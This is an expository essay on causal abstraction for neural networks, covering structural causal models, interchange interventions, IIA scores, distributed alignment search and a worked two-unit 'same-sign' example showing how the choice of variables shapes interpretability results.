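# Causal abstraction and interventions on neural networks when causes are not fixed variables

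## Neural networks as causal models

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. These steps produce intermediate numbers called activations, which anyone running the network on their own machine can read or overwrite. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behavior from its internals. This is needed because people design the training procedure but don't specify what the network learns from it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

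Much of the field's evidence comes from experiments in which researchers change some activations partway through a run, let the rest of the run proceed, and check whether the output changes as a proposed explanation predicts. These are causal experiments, and their theory comes from the general study of causation. From that theory, researchers most often apply causal abstraction to networks. This is the relation in which a simpler causal model matches a detailed one under corresponding interventions. Both the experiments and the theory presuppose a list of the things that can be changed. The choice of list is easy to overlook, and it becomes difficult when the apparent cause of an output is a relation between two units, a position on a curve, or something that differs from one input to the next.

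### Structural causal models

Writing causal claims as equations seems to go back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the practice its current form. A structural causal model consists of a signature, which lists the variables and the values each can take, and a set of equations that determine the values of variables from the values of others. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, whose values the equations determine. Each endogenous variable X has its own function, F_X, which takes the values of all the other variables and returns the value of X.

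Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, use a forest fire as their example. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes, ML be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and F be 1 if the forest burns, with each variable 0 otherwise. An exogenous variable determines L and ML. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, the equation for F is F = max(L, ML). If the fire needs both, it is F = min(L, ML). The equals sign assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left, as in a programming language, so a fire that starts in some other way does not make it true that someone dropped a match. The model is also acyclic, meaning that no variable influences itself through a loop, so once the exogenous variable is set, one can solve the equations in order and get exactly one solution.

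An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside the model. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) defines the result of setting X to x as a new model in which the constant equation X = x replaces the equation for X and all other equations stay the same. If lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match, but we then set ML to 0, the forest still burns in the first version of the model, because max(1, 0) is 1. In the second version it does not burn. An intervention changes nothing upstream of the altered variable, which distinguishes it from an observation. For example, a low barometer reading is good evidence of low air pressure, but pushing the needle up does not change the air pressure.

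The simplest statement in such a model is a primitive event, X = x, which means that the variable X has the value x. Primitive events can be combined with "and", "or" and "not" to describe complex facts, such as "lightning struck or someone dropped a match". An intervention is written [Y ← y]φ, which means that φ would hold if Y were set to y. Here φ can be any Boolean combination of primitive events, but the brackets can contain only variables and the values assigned to them. The best-known definition of causation in these models, due to Halpern and Pearl, similarly allows only primitive events and conjunctions of them as causes. This restriction is disputed, and Halpern and Pass now propose a way around it.

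### The computation graph

A neural network fits this format with almost no adjustment. The input is the exogenous variable, and the activations are endogenous variables. The equations are the network's arithmetic, with the trained weights as constants. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) states that a network's computation graph, the diagram of which quantity feeds into which, is by definition the full causal graph of how it turns inputs into outputs.

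The transformer, the design behind current language models, shows what the equations look like. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations for each token at each layer. That vector is the hidden state. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the update at layer ℓ as

h′ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′ + MLP(h′)

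Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions, and MLP is a small network that processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to the hidden state, so the hidden state at any layer is the initial encoding of the tokens plus the outputs of all earlier components.

To intervene on a hidden state, one replaces the value that these equations would give with another and computes the later layers as usual. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) borrows Pearl's notation and writes this as do(h := h̃), where h̃ is the replacement. A common measure of the result is the indirect effect, which is the difference between the normal run and the run with the intervention in some number that summarizes the output, such as the probability of a particular answer.

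Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and manipulate the small-scale variables of a neural network exactly. Someone who models the weather or an economy has to guess at the equations and can rarely set a variable at will. In one sense, they add, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. But a correct account in terms of weights and activations is far too long and opaque for anyone to understand. People want an account with fewer variables, and the computation graph does not determine which variables those should be.

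### The list comes before the question

In Halpern and Pearl's framework, the modeler's choice of variables is partly subjective, and there may be no single right set. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, once the modeler has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations correctly describe the effects of interventions, and one can in principle check those equations.

The choice of variables can change whether an event counts as a cause. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. A model with three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters) is symmetric in the two throws, and both are causes under the definition that Halpern and Hitchcock use. A second model of the same events adds a variable for whether Suzy's rock hits and another for whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle, with an equation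 that keeps Billy's rock from hitting if Suzy's already has. In this model, only Suzy's throw is a cause.

Some lists of variables are better than others. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes this while accepting that many methods of causal inference reach different conclusions from different variables. One of the firmer constraints is that different variables should not stand for logically related events. Halpern and Hitchcock rule out lists that break this constraint, because an intervention must be able to set each variable independently of the rest. For example, if a model has one variable for "Martha says hello" and another for "Martha says hello loudly", setting the first to "no" and the second to "yes" describes something that could not happen.

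### What counts as a feature

The obvious variables for a causal model of a network are its neurons, meaning the individual entries of the activation vectors. Neurons are part of the network itself, and a researcher can go through them one at a time. Going through every set of neurons is impractical in a large network, because n neurons form 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. A worse problem is that single neurons are often polysemantic, which means that one neuron responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts and changing it affects behavior connected with each of them. For example, a neuron that is active for capitalized words, animal names and one-digit numbers is a valid variable in a causal model but a poor unit of explanation.

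Treating larger components as the variables leaves fewer variables to consider. An attention head is one of several units that work in parallel inside an attention module, and a model has far fewer heads than neurons. But a head's output is a whole vector, which usually serves several purposes at once, and Mueller and colleagues note that altering one head can lead others to compensate. One can even treat a full layer as a single variable. But everything the network computes has to pass through that layer, so replacing its entire state with its state from a second input always gives the output for the second input, which explains very little.

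Many researchers have moved in the other direction, to quantities that are not components at all. A direction is a weighted sum of neurons, α·h₁ + β·h₂ and so on, with the same weights for every input. The weights are not part of the computation graph. Someone has to choose or learn them, and the supply of possible directions is infinite. A sparse autoencoder cuts the supply down by learning a finite dictionary. It is a second, smaller network that encodes a hidden state h as

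f = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

and then rebuilds an approximation of h from f, where W_e, b_d and b_e are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training pushes most entries of f to zero on any given input. Each entry corresponds to one element of the dictionary, and these elements are often easier to interpret than neurons. They are also sensitive to the experimenter's settings. A larger dictionary may split one element into several finer ones, and nothing in the method identifies the correct degree of fineness. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws the natural conclusion that such features, considered as mechanisms, are underdetermined.

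Researchers have used the word "feature" for nearly everything on these lists. Joshi and colleagues count four uses in mechanistic interpretability: individual neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements, and the nodes of circuits, which are subnetworks that account for a particular behavior. They define a feature in purely geometric terms, as a subspace of a (possibly re-described) activation space, and leave it to experiments to determine whether the subspace means anything. Barez and colleagues include meaning in their definition. For them, a feature is a geometric structure in activation space, possibly curved, whose activation predicts, and is causally relevant to, the presence or expression of some concept. They also caution that a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests may be only one of several internal structures that bear on refusal. This caution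 applies to every list above.

In all of these uses, "feature" can also mean either something inside the network or a property of the input, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend the philosophers' terms "vehicle" for the internal item and "content" for what it represents. The distinction matters for causal models because an intervention inside the network has to overwrite a vehicle. Someone who says "the network uses the sentiment of the review" has named a content, but not the neurons, direction or other structure they would have to change to test the claim.

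Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Mueller and colleagues reach a similar view on practical grounds. They use "mediator" for whatever unit a study places between input and output, and they match mediators to goals. Neurons, heads or layers may be enough for locating a behavior, while subspaces spread over many neurons suit tests of a specific hypothesis. This view seems right, but their survey gives a reason for caution, because a mediator learned by optimization may capture something that was not originally in the network.

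### The same-sign network

An invented example, small enough to write out in full, shows what a list of neurons can leave out. Call it the same-sign network. It has two hidden units, h1 and h2. Each takes the value +1 or −1 depending on the input, and every combination of the two occurs for some input. There are two outputs:

- y = 1 if h1·h2 > 0, and y = 0 otherwise
- z = 1 if h1 > 0, and z = 0 otherwise

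| h1 | h2 | h1·h2 | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |

The output z is 1 exactly when the primitive event h1 = +1 holds. No primitive event about a hidden unit does the same for y, because knowing h1 alone or h2 alone is not enough to determine whether y is 1. The value of y depends on whether the two units have the same sign, which is a complex fact. With only two values per unit, one can write this fact as "h1 = +1 and h2 = +1, or h1 = −1 and h2 = −1". If the units could take any real value, there would be infinitely many such cases, and one would have to state the numerical relation itself, h1·h2 > 0.

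No weighted sum a·h1 + b·h2 exceeds a threshold c exactly when y is 1. The sum h1 + h2, for example, shows whether the signs agree, but its values when they agree, 2 and −2, lie on either side of its value when they differ, 0. For any weights a and b, a + b and −(a + b) would both have to exceed c, so c would have to be negative. But a − b and −(a − b) would both have to be at most c, so c would also have to be zero or more.

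Let s be +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they differ. Adding s to the list as a third variable creates the problem of Martha's greeting, because h1 = +1, h2 = −1, s = +1 is a contradiction. Replacing h2 with s avoids this problem. The four combinations of values of (h1, s) correspond one-to-one to the four rows of the table, and h2 can be recovered as h1·s. On the new list, y = 1 exactly when s = +1, which is a primitive event. The event h2 = +1, which was primitive on the old list, is now the complex fact that h1 and s have the same sign.

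## How causal abstraction tests an algorithm against a network

Suppose a researcher suspects that a network solves its task by following a short algorithm, such as one that keeps a running total. Causal abstraction compares the two as causal models, with the network as the low-level model L and the algorithm as the high-level model H.

### Matching states and matching interventions

Two maps connect the models. The map τ (tau) takes each complete state of L, meaning a value for every variable, to a complete state of H. The map ω (omega) takes interventions on L to interventions on H. H is an exact transformation of L if

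τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I))

for every low-level intervention I that ω covers. Here Solve(L_I) is the state that the network's equations produce after the intervention. One can run the altered network and translate the resulting state, or translate the intervention and run the altered algorithm, and both routes have to end in the same place.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that this condition is too weak, because a convenient choice of ω can hide important differences between the models. They remove the choice by letting τ determine ω. An intervention on L then corresponds to an intervention on H if τ maps the set of low-level states consistent with the L intervention exactly onto the set of high-level states consistent with the H intervention. In one of their examples, 99 people vote on a proposition, and the high-level model replaces the individual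 votes with totals G1, G2 and G3 for three groups of 33. Fixing every vote in the first group, with 20 in favor, corresponds to setting G1 to 20. Fixing only voter 3's vote to "yes" does not correspond to any intervention on G1, because G1 could still be anything from 1 to 33.

Researchers who study networks mostly use a stricter relation from the same paper, constructive abstraction. It divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups called cells. Each high-level variable has its own cell and a function that computes its value from the values in that cell. A leftover cell can hold variables that the algorithm ignores. In the voting example, the cells are the groups of voters and the function is addition. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes constructive abstraction as perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction and as especially useful for AI models.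 A looser relation, strong abstraction, does not require a separate cell for each high-level variable. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is also constructive under mild technical conditions, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples that are not.

Geiger and colleagues show that every such pairing of cells with high-level variables breaks down into three operations: dropping some variables, merging the variables in each cell into one, and merging values. Much of a high-level model's explanatory value often comes from merging values. If a bird pecks at any red target, a variable with the values "red" and "not red" explains the pecking better than one that separates crimson from scarlet.

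### Swapping a partial sum

Researchers cannot check every possible intervention on a network, so in practice they check a particular kind. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains this kind using a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The proposed algorithm computes a partial sum S1 = x + y, keeps the third digit as W = z, and then outputs S1 + W. The hypothesis is that one hidden location, u1, holds S1 and another, u2, holds W.

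Suppose the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). On the base, the algorithm has S1 = 3 and W = 3 and outputs 6. On the source, it has S1 = 9. If we run the base again but set S1 to 9, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. To do the same to the network, we run it on the source, record the activation at u1, and then run it on the base with the recorded activation substituted at u1. This is an interchange intervention. If the network also outputs 12, this is evidence that u1 has the same causal role as S1. If the outputs match for every base and source, and also match for the corresponding swaps at u2, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

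The swap tests whether a location affects the output as well as whether it contains the right information. Suppose a second network has three hidden units, u1 = x + y, u2 = x + y + z and u3 = z, and its output is just u2. A probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from activations, will find the partial sum in u1 with perfect accuracy. But u1 has no effect on the output, so swapping it between our two inputs leaves the answer at 6. Geiger and Lu's team uses this network to argue that probes cannot establish what a representation does.

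Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) turns the test into a score. It is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts:

IIA = (swaps with matching outputs) / (all swaps tested)

The second network has 1,000 possible inputs, which make a million ordered pairs of base and source. Swapping u1 never changes the output, so the output matches the prediction only if the two inputs have the same partial sum, as they do in 6.7% of pairs. Swapping u2 carries over the entire answer from the source, which matches the prediction only if the third digits are equal, as they are in 10% of pairs. Yet the network adds correctly on every input. As Stanford AI Lab notes in its introduction to the method, a network can have perfect accuracy on a task without perfect IIA.

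Interchange interventions are more practical than setting activations by hand because a run on a suitable source input supplies the activations that mean "the partial sum is 9", so nobody has to work them out in advance. In their 2025 theory, Geiger and colleagues define a function for each intermediate cell that maps the activations the cell has on an input to the value the high-level variable has on the same input. If two inputs produce the same activations but require different high-level values, the function does not exist and the abstraction fails. The function assigns no value to activations that no input produces.

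IIA is an average, so it can be high even if the algorithm fails completely on some small class of inputs. It also depends on which pairs the researcher tests. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat it as one case of a more general measure of approximate abstraction, in which the researcher chooses how to compare states, how often each intervention occurs, and how to combine the results. They also mention a stricter alternative, which takes the largest error over all interventions.

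### An early test on language

The 2021 paper also applied the method to trained networks. The task was natural language inference, in which the network classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Both were sentences built from templates with slots for quantifiers, adjectives, nouns, negation, an adverb and a verb. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A tree-shaped algorithm produces the correct labels by computing the logical relation between matching words, then between matching phrases, and finally between the two sentences.

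Geiger and Lu's team trained two networks on 500,000 examples. BERT, an early transformer, labeled 88.50% of the test examples correctly, while a bidirectional LSTM, an older design that processes words in sequence, labeled 46.32% correctly. To test whether BERT had learned something like the tree, the researchers examined 14 intermediate steps in the algorithm. For each step, they simplified the algorithm so that the step was its only intermediate variable, then looked for a location in the network that played the same causal role. They searched the hidden states in 11 layers at a few hand-picked token positions.

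They sampled 1,000 examples, which gives a million ordered pairs, and used only examples that the network labeled correctly. They did not expect perfect agreement, so they looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap, in either direction, gave the output the algorithm predicted. At least one swap in the set also had to change the algorithm's answer, since otherwise the variable might have no effect on it.

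The best result was for the relation between the two object noun phrases, such as "odd idea" in the premise and "idea" in the hypothesis. For BERT, the largest set contained 383 examples (38.3%), with the variable in the fourth layer, above the premise's object adjective. The next best step, negation, reached 21.4%. For the LSTM, the noun-phrase relation reached 0.7%, and no step exceeded 2.5%. With probes, in contrast, the team found the noun-phrase relation at nearly every location it examined in BERT.

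The difference between the two networks is hard to explain unless BERT computes something like this relation, but the evidence for the exact algorithm is weaker. All 22 neighboring algorithms, whose intermediate variable depended on slightly different words, did worse, but one that added the premise's subject noun reached 37.2%, only 11 examples fewer than the original algorithm. The training data also included matching phrases labeled with their relations, and without these BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.51%. So the training had in effect taught BERT the intermediate steps that were later found in it. The 383 examples are also identified only as those on which the swaps worked. Without an independent description of them, nobody can predict whether the algorithm applies to a new example.

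### What researchers fix in advance

Researchers make several choices before any of these tests begins.

The low-level variables must be chosen before the test. The 2025 theory's formal definition of a causal model starts from "a fixed set of variables", and every later definition refers back to it. The BERT study used whole hidden states as its variables, each at one layer and token position, so it could not have picked out a single neuron or a direction within a hidden state.

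The researcher also supplies the algorithm, including its variables and the graph of their dependencies. A swap can show that a proposed algorithm is wrong, but it does not reveal a better one. In later methods that learn where the variables are, the researcher still supplies the algorithm. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the network and the algorithm as fixed and says that training adjusts only the alignment between them.

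The cells of the partition cannot overlap, so a neuron assigned to one variable is unavailable to another. Suppose an algorithm for the same-sign network has a variable A for the sign of h1, which determines z, and a variable S for whether the signs of h1 and h2 agree, which determines y. A depends on h1 and S depends on both units, so no partition of the units gives each variable all the units it depends on. With one input for each row of the table, there are 16 ordered pairs of base and source. If the cell for S contains only h2, swapping it gives the predicted y only in the 8 pairs where base and source have the same h1. If the cell contains both units, y is always right, but the swap also gives z its source value when it should keep its base value, so both outputs are right in only 8 pairs. An algorithm without A and z would fit perfectly, and so does the full algorithm if we describe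 the network by h1 and s instead of h1 and h2.

Changing the list can therefore create or destroy an abstraction. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) take a fixed division of the low-level variables into blocks, one for each high-level variable, and prove which changes preserve every constructive abstraction based on those blocks. One can re-describe the inside of each block in any invertible way, and one can reorder variables that have the same possible values, as long as one tracks which variables belong to which block. Any other change breaks at least one such abstraction.

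Their counterexample is the same-sign relation in another notation. It replaces two bits (x1, x2) with (x1 ⊕ x2, x2), where ⊕ gives 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. In the new variables, the intervention "set x1 to 0" becomes "copy the second variable into the first". This is not an ordinary intervention, because the value it assigns depends on the current state. In the same-sign network, "set h2 to +1" likewise becomes "give s whatever value h1 has". Some abstractions still hold after changes that mix blocks, but one has to check each case individually. If the high-level variables are x1 ⊕ x2 and x3 ⊕ x4, adding x3 to both x1 and x2 leaves x1 ⊕ x2 unchanged, because the two additions cancel.

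The analyst must also choose the size of each cell. A cell can be too small to include everything the network uses, or so large that it carries other information along with the variable, as with z above. Cells also tend to have many more possible values than the variables they stand for, so setting the partial sum to 9 may not determine which activation vector to use. An interchange intervention uses the one from the source run. Zaghw and colleagues instead chose the suitable value nearest the current one when they edited the internal representations of small networks trained on synthetic data. They transferred these edits to four other networks with little error, after excluding six that did not reconstruct their inputs well enough. Their theorem and experiment both concern whole blocks, and they take the division into blocks as given.

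Finally, the test has to use the same cell for every input. This was easy in the BERT study because the dataset filled empty slots with blank tokens, which kept the object adjective at the same position in every sentence. Ordinary text has no such slots, so the position varies. Even at a fixed position, a network might store the same information in different neurons for different inputs, and this would count as a failure in a test that uses a single site.

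These choices combine into what Stanford AI Lab calls an "astronomically large set" of alignments to test. The lab suggests narrowing the set with probes and with estimates of how much each location contributes to the output. These shortcuts save time, but they can exclude the right alignment before anyone tests it with a swap.

### What the 2025 theory relaxes

Much of this rigidity comes from ordinary interventions, which replace a variable's whole equation. This doesn't work well for a quantity spread over several neurons, because changing that quantity means altering part of each neuron's value and leaving the rest alone. Geiger and colleagues extend the theory to interventionals, which take the existing equations and return new ones, so they can keep some of what the old equations computed.

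This by itself would allow almost any change to a model, and most such changes do not isolate a part of it. The theory therefore singles out sets of interventionals that behave like ordinary interventions in two respects. Setting two different things has the same result in either order, and setting the same thing twice has the same result as the second setting alone. Setting single digits of a variable's value meets both conditions. For example, setting the tens digit of 472 to 9 gives 492. The tens digit is not a variable in the original model, but it can be treated as one in a new model. Flipping a binary variable does not qualify, because flipping it twice restores the original value, which is not the result of the second flip alone.

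In the new theory, a high-level variable no longer has to correspond to a set of neurons. It can correspond to a direction, a digit or, in the same-sign network, s. Geiger and colleagues did not want to build in the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions, and they treat any particular decomposition as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

They still keep a list of variables. Any set of interventionals that meets the two conditions is equivalent to ordinary interventions on some list, and their definition of a feature requires a bijection (a one-to-one re-description of the whole state) from the neurons to that list. The partition into cells comes after this step and works as before. The algorithm is still given, and the same bijection applies to every input. But the researcher can now choose from many more lists, so many that without some limit on the bijection, almost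 any algorithm can fit almost any network.

Their worked example is close to the same-sign network. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, and it compares the two. In the team's hand-built network, four neurons handle each pair, so each of these facts has its own cell. With 81 possible inputs, the team checked the swaps for all 6,561 combinations of a base and one source and all 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources, and the algorithm matched the network every time. In a network trained on the task, the algorithm was not visible in the weights, and the team needed a learned rotation of the hidden state to find it. "These two shapes are the same" is a complex fact about the input but an ordinary variable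 inside the hand-built network, and the theory handles complex facts by finding a list of variables on which they are simple.

### Inputs that always agree

One objection is that an algorithm can pass every test even when one of its variables is matched to the wrong part of the model. Suppose a model has two inputs, X1 and X2. It copies X1 into an intermediate variable X3 and then copies X3 into the output, while X2 has no effect on the output. Suppose the only inputs we consider are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Now take an algorithm that is a chain, Y1 → Y2 → Y3, in which each variable copies the one before. Let Y2 correspond to X3 and Y3 to the output, but let Y1 correspond to X2.

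On both inputs, the algorithm gives the right output. If we set Y2 to 0 or 1 and do the same to X3, the outputs still match. By this test, the chain is a valid abstraction, and we would conclude that X2 causes the output. The mistake shows up only on an input such as (1, 0), where the algorithm predicts 0 but the model outputs 1.

One reply is that an explanation should specify which inputs it covers. This one would cover only inputs where X1 = X2, and its predictions are correct for those. Some restriction is unavoidable, because for any algorithm that fits a model on a given set of inputs, one can construct another model that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on a new one. Networks may also use shortcuts that work on nearly all the inputs they receive, and an explanation of their typical behavior must be able to describe those shortcuts.

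The reply is that the complaint concerns the mechanism, not new inputs. Even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), X1 causes the output and X2 does not, so an explanation can predict correctly and still be wrong about the mechanism. This reply seems correct, because we can learn from a stated range of inputs where to rely on the algorithm's predictions, but not which of two perfectly correlated variables is the cause.

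To find that out, one has to change X2 without changing X1. Suppose the two were hidden units in a network. Swapping X2 alone from a source run on (1, 1) into a base run on (0, 0) would leave the output at 0, but the algorithm predicts 1, so the false alignment would fail. However, the swap creates an off-distribution state, X1 = 0 and X2 = 1, which no input in the permitted set produces. The evidence that separates the two candidates therefore comes from outside the range the explanation was meant to cover, and someone who distrusts such states cannot separate them by intervention. It is still reasonable to demand a stated range. The BERT result does not meet that demand, because only the swaps themselves pick out the 383 examples.

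### Who decides on the variables

A broader objection is that the choice of variables is subjective and no causal formalism can check it. Epidemiologists know the problem of ill-defined variables from questions like "does obesity cause death?", which has no definite answer until someone specifies how people's weight would change and over what period. "This attention head makes the model truthful" has the same defect, because "truthful" could mean many things even though the attention head is a precise object. On this view, using a finer intervention does not help, because a person still has to judge whether the result means what the researcher thinks.

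Defenders of causal abstraction concede part of this. Beckers and Halpern write that what counts as an inessential difference between two models is "to some extent in the eye of the beholder". Methods that learn variables from data still depend on human judgment, because somebody chooses the data, the form of the input, and the constraints on the variables. We usually judge those constraints by whether they give sensible results in cases where we already know what to expect.

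The proposed remedy is to make the judgment public. Researchers would describe each variable in plain language, for example "answers the user's request", and have a language model decide whether a text fits the description. People would then label a sample of the texts to check the model's decisions. The researchers would publish the description and labeling procedure with their code, so that a critic could go through a hundred examples and propose a better definition. Testing the effect of such a variable also requires pairs of texts that differ only in that variable. These pairs are hard to produce because a language model that rewrites a text to change one attribute tends to change others. One correction is to rewrite the text again to restore the attribute, then compare the two rewrites.

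This would improve many studies, especially those about properties like politeness or sentiment, where two teams may use the same word for different things. But in the terms that Williams and colleagues recommend, researchers can use human labels only to settle what content a variable has, and they need other evidence to show which vehicle, such as a neuron or a direction, carries that content inside the network.

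The choice of variables is also less arbitrary than the objection suggests. Once the variables and the cells are specified, interventions on the network can show that they are wrong. Aligning the partial sum with an idle unit gave an IIA of 6.7%, and agreement about the meaning of "partial sum" would not have raised it. The main difficulty is that several lists of variables can pass. The lists (h1, h2) and (h1, s) both fit the same-sign network exactly, and there is no text to label that would decide between them.

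## When a variable is a direction instead of a neuron

Researchers who study trained networks mostly look for directions, which are weighted sums of neurons. They seldom start from a list of variables like (h1, s), in which one variable is a product of two neurons.

### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, or as subspaces spanned by several directions. One neuron can contribute to many directions, which would explain why neurons are often polysemantic. The idea has roots in the 1980s, when the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described concepts in neural networks as patterns across many units. Geiger and colleagues point out in their 2025 theory paper that if the hypothesis is correct, rotating a hidden state should be enough to find the variables in it.

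One reason to expect variables to be directions is that a transformer's attention modules and MLPs begin by computing weighted sums of the hidden state's entries, so they can read anything stored along a direction in one step. Neuroscientists use a similar rule of thumb, that information a linear model can decode is probably easy for the rest of the brain to use. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing and syntax that all assume linear transformations will find the relevant variables if they exist. Researchers who assume this cannot distinguish a failed search from a missing variable.

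The hypothesis has exceptions, at least in small networks. Some recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols represent each symbol with a vector whose direction encodes the symbol and whose magnitude encodes its position. If a symbol occurs twice, the vectors for both occurrences lie on the same line, so no subspace belongs to a single position. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model when they wrote. A year later, in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) cited growing evidence that networks encode some of the information they use nonlinearly.

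### Rotate, swap, rotate back

The standard way to search for directions is distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It performs an interchange intervention in rotated coordinates. Suppose the hidden state has n entries, R is an n × n rotation matrix, and the algorithm's variable gets the first k of the rotated coordinates. The intervention then has five steps:

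1. Run the network on the base and on the source, and record the two hidden states b and s.
2. Rotate both, which gives Rb and Rs.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of Rb with those of Rs.
4. Rotate the result back with R⁻¹.
5. Put it in place of the base's hidden state and run the remaining layers.

If D is the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, the new hidden state is

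h̃ = R⁻¹(D·R·s + (I − D)·R·b)

With k = 1, this simplifies to b + ((s − b)·w)w, where w is a unit vector along the chosen direction. The intervention replaces the base state's value along w with the source's and changes nothing orthogonal to w.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q". The inputs p and q are each 0 or 1, the two hidden units h1 and h2 hold the input vector rotated by 20°, and the network outputs "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. Take the base input (0, 1), with hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1), with hidden state (0.60, 1.28). Setting p to its source value should change the base output to "true". If we replace only h1 with its source value, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs "false". If we first undo the rotation, the hidden states become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the first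 coordinate of the base then gives (1, 1), which rotates back to (0.60, 1.28), and the sum of 1.88 gives "true". The network implements the algorithm exactly, with p stored along a direction in the hidden space rather than in a single neuron.

We know the right angle in this example, but in a trained network, DAS learns R by gradient descent. For each pair of base and source, the algorithm provides the output that should follow from the swap, and the loss measures how far the network's output probabilities are from it. Training changes only R, not the network's weights or the algorithm. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and can have its own source. The remaining coordinates keep their base values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this leftover block as containing activity that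 has no effect on behavior.

DAS replaces a search through hand-picked sets of neurons with a search through a continuous range of directions. It also allows a neuron to help represent more than one variable. The blocks of coordinates still cannot overlap, but every neuron can contribute to every block.

### A new list of the same length

A rotation replaces one fixed list of variables with another. The n neurons become n coordinates, each a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, with the same weights for every input. The researcher still chooses the layer, the token position and how many coordinates to use, k, before training.

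As with any cell, k can be too small or too large. Boundless DAS, a variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k together with the rotation instead of requiring a manual search. It learns a mask that determines how much of each rotated coordinate comes from the source. It still uses the same subspace for every input.

### Swapping "same sign"

In the same-sign network, the units h1 and h2 are each +1 or −1, and y is 1 if h1·h2 > 0 and 0 otherwise. The simplest algorithm for y has one intermediate variable, S, which represents whether the signs agree. Replacing the base value of S with its source value should give y its source value in all 16 ordered pairs of base and source.

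Swapping one neuron does so in only 8 pairs, which is no better than leaving the network alone, since base and source already have the same y in 8 pairs.

A rotation allows any direction w = (cos t, sin t), with t = 0° for h1 and t = 90° for h2. Start from the base (1, −1), where the signs differ, and try to make them agree. With the source (1, 1), the altered state is (1 + sin 2t, −cos 2t), and the product of its two units is

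−cos 2t · (1 + sin 2t)

With the source (−1, −1), the altered state is (−cos 2t, −1 − sin 2t), and the product is

cos 2t · (1 + sin 2t)

Both swaps succeed only if both products are positive, but one product is the negative of the other. So at least one swap fails at every angle. By symmetry, the same holds for the base (−1, 1).

If the base is (1, 1) and the source's signs differ, the two products are cos 2t · (1 − sin 2t) and its negative. Both swaps succeed only if neither product is positive, so both must be zero. That happens when cos 2t = 0, as at 45°, but then all four swaps that should create agreement fail. Either way, at least 4 of the 16 swaps fail, so no direction can have more than 12 successful swaps. Every angle between 22.5° and 67.5° achieves 12.

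The table sorts the pairs by the effect the swap must have. In the last column, z must also keep its base value, as it should if only S has changed.

| What we swap | Base and source identical | Opposite states, same y | Agree → differ | Differ → agree | y right | y and z right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| h2 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
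| Direction at 60° | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 12 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Direction at 45° | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 12 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Both units | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

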